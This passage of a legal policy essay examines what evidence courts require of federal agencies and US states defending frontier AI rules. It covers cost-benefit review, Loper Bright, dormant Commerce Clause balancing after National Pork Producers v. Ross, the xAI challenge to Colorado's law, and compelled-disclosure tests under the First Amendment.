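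EPA had counted only the lives saved up to 2000 and treated all later ones as unquantified benefits. The judges accepted that unquantified benefits could decide a close case but would not let EPA use them as a "trump card". They pointed to the ban on asbestos pipe, which would cost $43 million to $76 million for each life saved.

That figure is accurate but selective. EPA expected the whole ban to save 148 to 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life. Most of the benefit came from brakes and similar products, and the judges suggested they might have upheld the ban on asbestos brakes for new vehicles if EPA had studied the alternatives properly. A rule that combines cheap protections with very expensive ones is therefore easy for opponents to attack.

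According to Rothschild (2024), EPA did not try to ban a chemical under the Act again after this defeat. The ban on new uses of asbestos survived, as did the bans on five types of product, including corrugated paper and flooring felt, according to EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase-Out Federal Register Notices*. Congress removed the "least burdensome" requirement in 2016, and in 2024 EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still imported into the country.

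The Supreme Court has required an agency to consider costs even where the statute does not mention them. The Clean Air Act allowed EPA to regulate toxic emissions from power plants if this was "appropriate and necessary", and EPA decided that cost was irrelevant to whether it should regulate. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year. The direct benefits it could express in money were $4 million to $6 million a year, although reductions in other pollutants raised the total to at least $37 billion.

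In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that EPA could not reasonably interpret "appropriate" as allowing it to ignore cost altogether. Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion did not require EPA to put a money value on every effect, and the Court did not decide whether the benefits of reducing other pollutants counted. Justice Elena Kagan objected that EPA had considered costs later, when it set the emission limits.

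### The duty to consider capital formation

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, has to consider how its rules affect "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". Capital formation means raising money for businesses to invest, so this is very close to having to consider whether a rule would deter investment.

In *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011), the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to federal agencies, showed how strictly judges can enforce this duty. The SEC had adopted a rule that let shareholders who had held at least 3% of a company's voting power for three years put candidates for the board on the company's ballot. The SEC expected the rule to improve boards and raise share values.

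The judges found several gaps in its case:

- The SEC made no estimate of what companies would spend on opposing these candidates, although recent contests at large companies had cost $4 million to $14 million.
- It relied on two weak studies of the benefits and dismissed the studies that pointed the other way. One of those found that companies with dissident directors did 19% to 40% worse than their peers over two years.
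- It did not properly answer the objection that unions and state pension funds might use the rule to win concessions for themselves.

The court struck the rule down because the SEC had not adequately analysed its economic effects. It did not find that the rule would reduce investment, and the companies won without proving any such loss. Earlier cases had let an agency choose whichever estimates it found most convincing. Guynn (2013) reads the decision as going further and requiring judges to check the quality of the agency's analysis.

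In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2023), the Fifth Circuit was just as strict about a rule that would have required companies to disclose buybacks of their own shares and explain the reasons for them. The SEC said that it couldn't quantify most of the rule's economic effects, and asked commenters for information that would help. Some suggested ways to measure the effects. The judges held that the SEC should have considered these suggestions, and that it had not shown that improperly motivated buybacks were a genuine problem. They gave the SEC 30 days to fix the rule, and struck it down in December 2023 after the SEC failed to do so.

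### When judges accept uncertainty

Other courts have upheld decisions that rested on much less data. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld a Nuclear Regulatory Commission rule for licensing power plants. Under the rule, licensing boards had to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release no radiation into the environment. No permanent storage site existed, so nobody could check the assumption.

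The Court upheld it without dissent. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science". The Commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption only for a limited purpose, and offset it with pessimistic assumptions about other stages of the fuel cycle. Deference here helped the companies that wanted to build. Courts would also defer to an agency that judged frontier AI models to be safe enough, and safety groups would find that judgement hard to overturn.

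The closest precedent for an AI reporting rule is *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC* (2013). After the 2008 crisis, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives markets, required more investment funds that traded derivatives to register and report to it. It argued the information would help it spot dangers to the financial system. The funds complained that the CFTC had not quantified how much this information would help prevent a future crisis.

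The D.C. Circuit had struck down the SEC's ballot rule two years earlier, but this time it sided with the CFTC. It wrote that the law "does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". The CFTC was required by statute to consider costs and benefits, and the judges thought a reasoned discussion of the benefits was enough. Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA under President Barack Obama, has speculated that even a rule costing $600 million could survive without a figure for its benefits if it was meant to prevent a financial crisis.

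In *FCC v. Prometheus Radio Project*, the Supreme Court accepted the FCC's prediction despite thin data. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for a unanimous Court that the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make rules, does not require agencies to conduct or commission their own studies. An agency regulating AI would therefore not have to run its own experiments unless the statute behind its rule required them.

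### Why the results differ

How closely courts check an agency's case depends in large part on the wording of the statute. OSHA had to find a significant risk because its Act referred to standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. But the same Act required it to protect workers from toxic materials as far as "feasible", and in its 1981 cotton dust decision the US Supreme Court upheld a limit that OSHA had set without weighing costs against benefits. Asbestos producers benefited from the words "least burdensome", and the SEC's opponents benefited from "capital formation".

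Even the SEC can win in court without measuring a rule's benefits when Congress has already decided that the rule is needed. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit accepted the SEC's economic analysis of a rule Congress had ordered on minerals from war zones in central Africa, although the SEC couldn't measure the humanitarian benefit.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would put an agency in a fairly strong position because it requires rules but not a cost-benefit comparison. Opponents would have to argue that cost is an important aspect of the problem under *State Farm*, or that *Michigan* applies. If Congress added a duty to consider investment or innovation, opponents could also rely on *Business Roundtable*, and the agency would need economists as much as AI experts.

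The severity of a rule also matters, although the general test doesn't mention it. The Fifth Circuit imposed a heavier burden on a ban because of the wording of one Act, so its reasoning doesn't automatically apply to rules made under other Acts. In practice, though, a harsher rule gives its opponents more costs to document and the agency a larger number of milder alternatives to rule out.

The main difference between the derivatives rule, which survived, and the buyback rule, which was struck down, was how the agencies dealt with the evidence. The severity of the rules doesn't explain the different outcomes, since both only required companies to disclose information. The CFTC explained why nobody could calculate the value of preventing a crisis. The SEC made a similar claim about the effects of buyback disclosure, but didn't explain why the methods commenters had offered wouldn't work. The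 Supreme Court also takes unanswered objections seriously. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it blocked an air pollution rule because EPA had probably failed to explain whether the rule still made sense if some of the states it covered dropped out.

The choice of court probably mattered as well. Many statutes let challengers choose between several appeals courts, and the US Chamber of Commerce brought the buyback case in the Fifth Circuit with two Texas business groups. An AI developer headquartered in Texas could often sue there too. Each court decides only a few such cases, so it's hard to tell how much the outcomes depend on the judges' attitudes and how much on the facts. But an agency would be unwise to prepare a record that only a sympathetic court would accept. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by sending all challenges to one named court.

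### What *Loper Bright* changed

Since the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges must find the best reading of a statute themselves. In the earlier asbestos case, the Fifth Circuit accepted EPA's view that it could ignore its ban's effects on other countries, because the court found that view a "rational construction" of the Act. Today the court would have to decide for itself whether the Act allows EPA to ignore those effects.

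Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, argues that before reviewing an agency's reasoning, judges must identify the power that Congress gave the agency, define its limits, and check that the agency stayed within them. An excellent study of AI risk would not make a rule lawful if Congress never authorised it.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to require regular reports on AI models would have been vulnerable to a legal challenge. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government survey industries important to national defence. A judge would have had to decide whether that power covered such reports, without deferring to the department's interpretation.

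*Loper Bright* did not change how courts review an agency's facts, predictions and policy choices. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires deferential review of these. He also accepted that Congress can give an agency discretion by using words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", though judges decide how far that discretion goes. In 2025 the Court also told judges to defer to an agency's reasonable choices about how far to study environmental effects, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a dispute about a railway in Utah.

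The line between law and fact will not always be clear for AI. Judges would decide whether "catastrophic risk" includes a model that helps to build more dangerous models, because that is a question of law. How likely that model is to contribute to a disaster is a question of fact and prediction, so judges would defer to the agency if it gave good reasons for its answer.

### Incident reports and training licences

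A federal agency would need a very different record to support each of two possible rules. The first would require frontier developers to report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. The second would forbid them to train a model above a set amount of computing power without a licence from the agency.

| What the agency must support | Incident reports | Licence before training |
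|---|---|---|
| Legal power | A statute that lets it collect this information | A statute that clearly lets it forbid training |
| Danger | Known incidents or credible expert concern, and a plausible use for the reports | A finding that models above the threshold pose a significant risk, and that licensing would reduce it |
| Costs | Staff time, number of companies, overlap with state reporting duties | Also delays, cancelled models, lost benefits to users and effects on investment |
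| Alternatives | Why voluntary or existing reports are not enough | Why reports, audits or tests before release would not reduce the risk enough |
| Objections | Answers on confidentiality, deadlines and the definition of an incident | Answers to serious studies that predict little risk or a large loss of investment |

A reporting rule fits well with the cases in which courts deferred to the agency. The agency could argue, as the CFTC did, that it needs information to prevent a crisis and can't quantify the value of that information in advance. It would not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely.

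In the Benzene case, Stevens wrote that OSHA could require air monitoring and medical tests even below the exposure limit, partly to check whether it had set the limit correctly. According to a Department of Justice brief, OSHA later found too little evidence of a significant risk to justify lower cotton dust limits in mills that make cottonseed oil. But all the medical experts recommended health checks for the workers, partly to gather evidence for a proper assessment. OSHA required the checks, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the requirement in 1987. An AI agency could argue by analogy that it needs less evidence to ask for reports than to restrict training.

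The agency could still lose if it was careless. The buyback case shows that an agency can't ask the public for help with its figures and then ignore the replies. If developers sent in their own estimates of staff time, the agency would have to use them or explain why it preferred its own. It should also explain how it would use the reports, because a judge may doubt the value of information that nobody plans to use.

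A reporting rule would usually pass a cost-benefit test. The Commerce proposal would have required 5,000 hours of work a year, at a cost of roughly $500,000. A rule with that cost would break even if it reduced the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster by 1 in 2,000. The agency couldn't prove a reduction of that size, but could reasonably call it plausible.

If delays and cancelled projects caused by the licence cost $2 billion a year, an invented figure, no reduction in the yearly chance of a $1 billion disaster could justify that cost. Licensing would have to reduce the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by at least 0.2 percentage points to break even. The agency would therefore need evidence that disasters much larger than $1 billion are possible, and some basis for estimating how often licensing would prevent them. It could rely on expert judgement, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission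 did, if it disclosed the disagreements between experts and explained which views it accepted.

A court could strike down the licence for lack of legal authority before examining this evidence. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. A power to stop the largest AI companies from training new models would very probably have that significance.

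A licence also requires the developer to show that its plans are safe before it begins. OSHA tried to shift this burden to industry through its cancer policy but lost in court. Stevens noted that Congress itself had shifted the burden for some other toxic substances, so a licensing statute should state explicitly that the applicant must prove safety.

Even with such a statute, the agency would have to justify its threshold for requiring a licence. It would need evidence that computing power is a reasonable guide to danger, and that models just above the line are riskier as a group than those below it. Courts give agencies some freedom over exactly where to draw a line, but an agency that copied the figure of 10^26 operations from SB 53 would have to explain why it still made sense.

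The agency should also study how developers might avoid the licence, such as by training abroad or splitting the work into several smaller models that each stay below the threshold. These responses are the equivalent of the asbestos substitutes. The agency would not need to investigate every possible response on its own initiative, but if an opponent produced credible evidence that the licence would move training to places with weaker safety rules, it would have to weigh that danger against the one it was trying to reduce. It would also have to answer predictions about lost investment, though courts have accepted opposite predictions from the FCC in net neutrality disputes.

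Even if the courts upheld the licensing rule, developers could challenge each refusal of a licence separately. The agency would need evidence about the particular model, because a general estimate of the risk from frontier AI would not be enough to explain why one company could train its next model and another could not.

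## Must a state show that its AI law is worth the burden on national commerce?

So far, only California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws in the United States. Their legislatures didn't have to satisfy OIRA or compile the kind of record a federal agency needs, but they can't disregard their laws' effects on the national market. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states, and the Supreme Court has long held that this power also limits what states may do, even on subjects where Congress has passed no law. Lawyers call this implied limit the dormant Commerce Clause.

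The main purpose of the dormant Commerce Clause is to prevent protectionism. New York, for example, could not keep out cheap milk from other states to protect its own dairy farmers. The frontier AI laws treat a developer in Texas the same as one in San Francisco or Manhattan, so a challenger would probably have to rely on *Pike* balancing, which covers laws that burden interstate commerce without discriminating against it.

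### How *Pike* balancing works

In *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state before shipping them out. The company would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant that it didn't need. The Supreme Court struck the order down. Courts now apply the test in roughly these steps:

1. The court checks that the law treats local and outside businesses alike and serves a legitimate local interest.
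2. The challenger must show a substantial burden on interstate commerce. If it can't, the case ends there and the court never examines the law's benefits.
3. The court identifies the "putative local benefits", meaning the benefits that the state claims for its own residents.
4. The court strikes the law down only if the burden is "clearly excessive" compared with those benefits. It may also consider whether the state could have achieved as much with less effect on other states.

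The challenger carries the burden of proof, and the wording of the test favours the state. "Putative" means supposed, so a state can rely on benefits it expects but hasn't demonstrated. "Clearly" means that a burden only slightly greater than the benefits isn't enough to strike down the law. Suppose a state AI law burdened interstate commerce by $20 million a year and brought local benefits worth $15 million. A federal agency would struggle to justify such a rule to OIRA, but a court would probably uphold the state law.

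States do sometimes lose because their evidence of a benefit is poor. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier (2026) recounts how Wisconsin restricted double-trailer trucks. The state had no sound evidence that the restriction made roads safer, and it didn't rebut findings that longer trucks might be less dangerous. The Supreme Court struck the restriction down in 1978, and in 1981 it rejected a similar law from Iowa, whose safety interest the main opinion called "illusory". It would be much harder to show that a state's interest in preventing AI catastrophes is illusory, because opponents can't count them as they can truck accidents, which happen often.

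### The pork case

The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). In 2018 about 63% of California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the sale in the state of whole pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from those pigs' offspring. California imports almost all of its pork, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. Two farming organisations sued, estimating that producers would need $290 million to $348 million of additional capital and that the cost of raising a pig would rise by about $13, or 9.2%.

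The lower courts dismissed the case without a trial, and the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal by five votes to four. All nine justices rejected the farmers' broadest argument, that a state law is almost always invalid if its practical effect is to control business in other states. They disagreed under *Pike* about whether judges could weigh a moral aim against financial costs and whether the farmers had described a substantial burden.

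| Justices | Could judges weigh the costs against the benefits? | Did the farmers describe a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Dismiss the case |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Dismiss the case |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Dismiss the case |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send it back to the appeals court |

Six justices thought judges could weigh a state law's benefits against its burden on national commerce, and five thought the burden in this case was substantial. The farmers still lost, because only four justices held both views.

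Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that no legal rule tells a judge how to compare a farmer's expenses with a voter's objection to cruelty. He quoted Justice Scalia, who had likened the task to deciding whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. Chief Justice Roberts replied that judges often must make such comparisons. For example, they have weighed a city's interest in clean streets against freedom of speech, and a patient's privacy against the public's interest in solving a crime.

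*Pike* balancing therefore survives, but a challenger now has to describe a heavier burden than the pork farmers did, or at least a different kind. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) attribute the finding of an insufficient burden to a majority, but only four justices joined that part of the opinion. They also write that the four dissenters would have struck down Proposition 12, but the dissenters only wanted the appeals court to reconsider the case and did not decide that the burden outweighed the benefits.

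An AI developer might get further than the pork producers did because of Justice Amy Coney Barrett. She thought the burden on the producers was substantial and voted against them only because judges couldn't compare it with a moral benefit. Frontier AI laws are meant to prevent deaths and property damage, which federal agencies regularly value in dollars. If Barrett agreed that judges could weigh those benefits against the burden, there could be five votes for letting a developer's case proceed. To win, the developer would still have to show that the burden outweighed the benefits.

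### Does lost investment count as a burden?

A company's own losses are usually not enough to show that a state law burdens national commerce too heavily. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), Maryland barred oil producers from running petrol stations in the state. Maryland had no oil producers of its own, so the whole burden fell on companies from elsewhere, and Exxon warned that some might leave. The Court upheld the law because other out-of-state companies could take over the business. It held that the Constitution protects the interstate market, not particular firms or their preferred way of operating.

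Justice Gorsuch and three colleagues applied *Exxon* to California's pork rule. They reasoned that if some farmers refused to give their pigs more room, others could supply California instead. A group of smaller producers had told the Court that they welcomed the opportunity.

Roberts distinguished between the cost of complying with a law and wider harm to a market. He noted that in a 1959 case about Illinois's mudguard rule, the Court had considered both the price of the mudguards, at least $30 a set, and the delay and danger of changing them at the state line. He thought Proposition 12 could cause similar market-wide harm. Producers sell cuts from a single pig in many states, so farmers might have to follow California's rules even if they didn't want to sell there. Justice Kavanaugh added that California buys 13% of the country's pork, too much for many producers to give up. Gorsuch objected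 that this reasoning would leave states with small markets freer to legislate than states with large ones.

Whether a chilling effect on AI investment counts as a burden on interstate commerce therefore depends on what happens to the money. If one developer cancels a project and a rival builds something similar, *Exxon* suggests that the burden is not substantial. The same is probably true if a company moves a laboratory from California to Texas. California loses jobs and tax revenue, but its own legislature chose to risk that loss, and the investment stays in the national market. The developer's case would be much stronger if a state law reduced total investment across the country.

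*Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982) offers some precedent for treating obstacles to investment as a burden. The Court struck down an Illinois law that let a state official hold up company takeovers anywhere in the country. Shareholders in every state could have lost the chance to sell at a good price. But Illinois could stop those deals directly, while a disclosure law at most makes an investment less attractive. Judges would want evidence of a net national loss, which is much harder to produce than a list of one company's compliance costs. In *Ross*, the four justices who found no substantial burden dismissed the harm to interstate commerce as speculative, even though the farmers had estimated how much capital they would need.

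### Do judges have the evidence?

In *The Evidence Gap*, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) argue that judges rarely have systematic data on either the costs or the benefits of a state law, both of which they need for *Pike* balancing. Both work for a16z, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and would benefit if courts struck down laws that raise those companies' costs. In *Pike* itself, the Supreme Court called Arizona's interest "minimal" without explaining how it had measured it. The Court has also never settled how far costs must exceed benefits to be "clearly" excessive. A law that costs $2 for every $1 of benefit might survive, but one that costs $3 or $4 might not.

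Ramaswamy and Perault expect mistakes in both directions. Courts may uphold expensive laws, and they may strike down useful laws with small costs because nobody recorded their benefits. Ramaswamy and Perault think the problem is becoming urgent because legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills by March 2026. They want legislatures and federal agencies to collect the missing evidence.

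Their diagnosis is largely right, but the lack of data hurts the challenger more than the state. The challenger has to prove its case, so a law will usually stand if the judge can't tell which side is right. But developers have the best information about their compliance costs. Ramaswamy and Perault suggest that firms may keep quiet for fear of reprisals from regulators, but a firm that sues a state has already accepted that risk. Nobody, however, knows how likely a catastrophe is or how much a law reduces that likelihood.

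Seven months earlier, the same two writers had claimed that many state AI laws impose costs that far outweigh their local benefits. They could hardly have known this without the data they now describe as missing. They worry most about start-ups, but few start-ups have the $500 million in revenue that triggers the main duties of SB 53.

Some judges and scholars conclude that courts should stop balancing. Gorsuch would leave the comparison to voters, and to Congress if an industry needs a single national rule. Donald Regan, a law professor whom Gorsuch cites in *Ross*, argued in 1986 that courts should only prevent protectionism, at least for laws on the movement of goods. Justice Thomas would go further, since in his view the whole doctrine "has no basis in the text of the Constitution" (quoted in Farlow, *Hal 9000 "among the Several States"*). If a majority took Gorsuch's position, a state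 could defend an AI law without any evidence that it was worth the burden, as long as the state wasn't favouring local companies.

Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) argues that the balancing test still applies but that state AI laws will usually pass it. The essay contrasts two laws about online pornography. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal court struck down a New York law because publishers at the time couldn't tell which readers were in New York. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld age checks in Texas and acknowledged how much the internet had changed. Companies can now detect where a user is and switch features on or off by state. The essay concludes that challengers will need concrete evidence that compliance is infeasible or excessively expensive, and that general claims about innovation won't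 be enough.

This argument works better for chatbots than for frontier models, because a company can switch off a feature in one state but can't train a separate frontier model for each state. The Texas case was also about free speech, so it only indirectly supports a conclusion about interstate commerce.

Farlow, a law student at Vanderbilt University, takes the opposite view. He fears that many different state laws could together nearly halt AI development, and thinks a burden of that size would almost certainly fail the test. It probably would, but he offers no evidence that such a halt is likely. Courts also normally judge one law at a time, and no single state would be responsible for the whole burden.

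### Frazier's case for a stricter limit

Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who wrote his paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, thinks *Ross* left the dormant Commerce Clause too weak. He proposes an "obstruction doctrine", under which a state law would be unconstitutional if it did any of the following:

- cut off access to the national market;
- divided up a subject that needs one national rule;
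- hindered an established federal initiative.

He derives the doctrine from *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). Buck wanted to run buses between Seattle and Portland on a highway built with federal money. Washington State refused him a certificate because it thought the route already had enough transport. The Supreme Court ruled for Buck, since the refusal had more to do with preventing competition than with safety.

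The need for one national rule is greatest for frontier AI. Frazier's main example is *Southern Pacific Co. v. Arizona* (1945), in which the Court struck down Arizona's limit of 70 cars on freight trains. Trains elsewhere often had more than 125, so railways had to break them up before they entered Arizona and reassemble them afterwards, which cost them about $1 million. Frazier argues that New York's RAISE Act creates the same problem because a developer can't train one model to satisfy several states with different demands, so the strictest state would in effect regulate the whole country.

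Under Frazier's test, a court would ask only whether frontier AI needs a single national rule, so most of the evidence about an AI law would be irrelevant. New York could show that its law prevented disasters at very little cost and still lose. Frazier accepts that striking down a state law could leave the country with no rule if Congress didn't act.

The Supreme Court seems unlikely to adopt the doctrine soon. In *Ross*, the majority repeated that the Court has "only rarely" barred states from regulating a whole field, and only when a lack of uniformity would impede the flow of goods. Frazier admits that each part of his doctrine rests on a handful of cases, and that scholars should debate whether he has combined them correctly.

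His railway comparison doesn't fit the current laws very well either. California and New York require developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, but they don't prescribe how to train a model. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline. The comparison would fit better if two states demanded incompatible safeguards. It also suits SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, because that bill would have required developers to include a way to shut down their models.

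### Executive Order 14365 and *xAI v. Weiser*

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on enforcing such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to form an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws, partly for burdening interstate commerce. The department announced the task force in January 2026.

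The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and other agencies to explore withholding federal grants from the states that passed them. The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. As the *Harvard Law Review* essay explains, that takes a federal statute, a rule that Congress has authorised, or a court's decision that the state law is unconstitutional. So if the task force brings a *Pike* claim, it needs the same evidence a private company would.

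The order named only one state law, Colorado's SB 24-205, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law required companies to use reasonable care to prevent AI systems from discriminating unlawfully in decisions about things like jobs, loans and housing. It was due to take effect on June 30, 2026.

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on April 9. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, reports xAI's argument on commerce, which was that Colorado was regulating work done entirely elsewhere, since the company had its headquarters in California and no office in Colorado. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) adds that xAI objected to a law that could apply to any system affecting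 even one Colorado resident, and that it also brought a *Pike* claim.

xAI tried to use the state's lack of evidence against it. Its complaint stressed that the law contained no legislative findings showing that the discrimination it prohibited existed, according to KUNC's *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law* (2026). The complaint also quoted Governor Polis and five other leading Colorado Democrats, who had worried about the law's effects on innovation and competition. These quotations would have embarrassed Colorado in court, but they are opinions and don't measure any loss of investment. *Pike* doesn't require a legislature to write findings into a statute either. California did include findings in SB 53, so a similar complaint about that law would be weaker.

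The Justice Department joined the case on April 24. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the government's first attempt to overturn a state AI law since the order. The department relied on equal protection. Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, explain its argument that Colorado was forcing developers to discriminate, while also allowing them to discriminate to promote diversity. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) describes a broader complaint that also includes compelled speech and undue burdens. On either account, the department chose a case it could argue without having to show economic harm to the rest of the country.

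On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser. Weiser would not enforce the law until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's request to block it. xAI would make that request only after Colorado had finished writing the detailed rules for the law or any replacement. On May 14 Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, which relies mainly on notices to consumers and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

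When Colorado replaced the law, the court had not yet decided whether the law's burden on interstate commerce exceeded its benefits. Under the agreement, xAI could still ask the court to block the new law once the rules are final. The administration's campaign continued after the repeal. In July, Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a new federal proposal still singled out the old Colorado law.

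### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act might fare

xAI has also sued Minnesota, but that case doesn't test *Pike* either. In July 2026 the company challenged a state law against AI tools that create fake nude images, but only on grounds of free speech, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026). Neither Colorado's law nor Minnesota's concerns catastrophic risk. Frazier, writing that same month, argued that the RAISE Act is unconstitutional but did not mention any lawsuit against it.

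The Minnesota case does show the danger of waiting to sue. The judge refused to block the law, partly because xAI had sued three months after it passed and only days before it took effect. A developer that has complied with SB 53 since January 2026 would struggle to convince a court that it needs urgent relief. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, so a company that sued just before the act takes effect would have waited about a year. The company could still bring an ordinary lawsuit, but it would probably have to comply during the case.

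A developer would also struggle to show that the current disclosure duties are a substantial burden. The Commerce Department's 2024 reporting proposal would have cost the whole industry roughly $500,000 a year. A state law that cost ten times as much would cost about $5 million a year. Four justices in *Ross* were not persuaded by an estimate of at least $290 million in new capital. The yearly audits in Illinois will cost more, though a developer might be able to reuse much of the work to comply with other states' laws.

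New York and Illinois may be slightly more exposed to this challenge than California. Many leading developers are based in California, so its legislators must answer to local companies if a law is too expensive. Frazier quotes Justice O'Connor explaining that courts defer to state safety laws partly because local businesses usually bear the cost and can object through the state's own politics. A company in San Francisco can put less political pressure on New York's legislators. This difference wouldn't be enough to defeat New York's RAISE Act, though, because the law in *Exxon* was upheld even though its burden fell entirely on out-of-state companies.

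The states could have more trouble with the benefits, because *Pike* refers to local benefits. In *Edgar*, the Court gave Illinois no credit for protecting shareholders who lived in other states. Assembly member Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, has said it was needed to keep people safe across the country and the world, but a court might count only the protection of New Yorkers.

If a tenth of the damage from a $1 billion disaster fell within the state, a law that burdened commerce by $5 million a year would have to reduce the yearly chance of that disaster by 1 in 20 to break even, instead of 1 in 200. For a $100 billion disaster, a reduction of 1 in 2,000 would be enough. New York wouldn't have to prove either figure, because the developer would have to show that the burden clearly exceeded the benefit.

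A state law that stopped developers from training or releasing a model would be much easier to challenge in court. Developers generally train a frontier model for the whole country, so a ban in one large state could delay its release everywhere, much as Illinois could delay a national takeover in *Edgar*. The developer could cite lost sales and postponed investment in every state. The state would have to explain why reports or audits wouldn't protect its residents nearly as well, and it would need much stronger evidence of the danger than SB 53's findings.

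## What must a state prove when its AI law compels disclosure?

A developer that can't show a heavy burden on interstate commerce may have a stronger argument that the state is forcing it to speak. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier AI mainly by making developers publish safety plans and report incidents, and the First Amendment limits compelled speech as well as censorship. Under heightened scrutiny, the closer review that courts give to many laws on speech, the state bears the burden of proof instead of the developer.

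In *The Coming AI Preemption War*, the law firm Manatt expects the Justice Department's task force to use this argument against SB 53. It expects states to reply that such laws regulate conduct and affect speech only incidentally. That reply is stronger for the duty to follow a safety framework than for the duty to publish one, because publishing a document is speech under almost any definition.

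### How much proof each test demands

The test a court applies depends mainly on the kind of speech involved. Commercial speech, roughly what a company says about its products or services, gets less protection than political or scientific opinion.

| Test | What it covers | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Factual, uncontroversial information about a company's own products or services | A harm that is more than hypothetical, a reasonable link between the disclosure and a substantial interest, and no undue burden on speech |
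| *Central Hudson* (intermediate scrutiny) | Other commercial speech | A real harm, and a law that directly reduces it without going further than necessary |
| *Turner* (intermediate scrutiny) | Laws that affect speech regardless of its content | Substantial evidence behind the legislature's prediction of harm, and a law that doesn't burden much more speech than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled statements, and most laws that restrict speech because of its content | A compelling interest, an actual problem, and no milder measure that would work as well |

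The standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) is the easiest of these for a state to meet. A lawyer in Ohio had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that fact. Ohio had no survey showing that readers had been confused, but the Court thought the advertisement could obviously mislead them.

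California lost in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). It had ordered unlicensed pregnancy centres to announce, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no medical licence. Justice Thomas, writing for five justices, held that the state had not shown a harm that was more than "purely hypothetical". California had no evidence that women visiting the centres were unaware that the staff were unlicensed.

The standard is higher for restrictions on commercial speech. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), Florida had barred accountants from approaching potential business clients uninvited because it feared fraud and a loss of independence. The Supreme Court rejected the ban because Florida had no studies or even anecdotes to support these fears. A state must show that the harms are real and that its rule will reduce them "to a material degree".

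Under a literal reading of *Edenfield*, almost any law against a disaster that has never happened would fail. The two *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* decisions allow more reliance on prediction. Congress had required cable systems to carry local broadcast channels, fearing that many stations would otherwise lose their audiences and close. In 1994 the Supreme Court accepted that legislators must sometimes forecast events without complete proof, but sent the case back because the government hadn't shown that the stations were really in danger.

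The parties then spent 18 months gathering tens of thousands of pages of evidence. In 1997 the Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The majority asked whether Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence, not whether its forecast was correct. This standard would help a state defending an AI law, but Congress could point to stations that cable companies had already dropped, while legislators who predict an AI catastrophe have less to extrapolate from.

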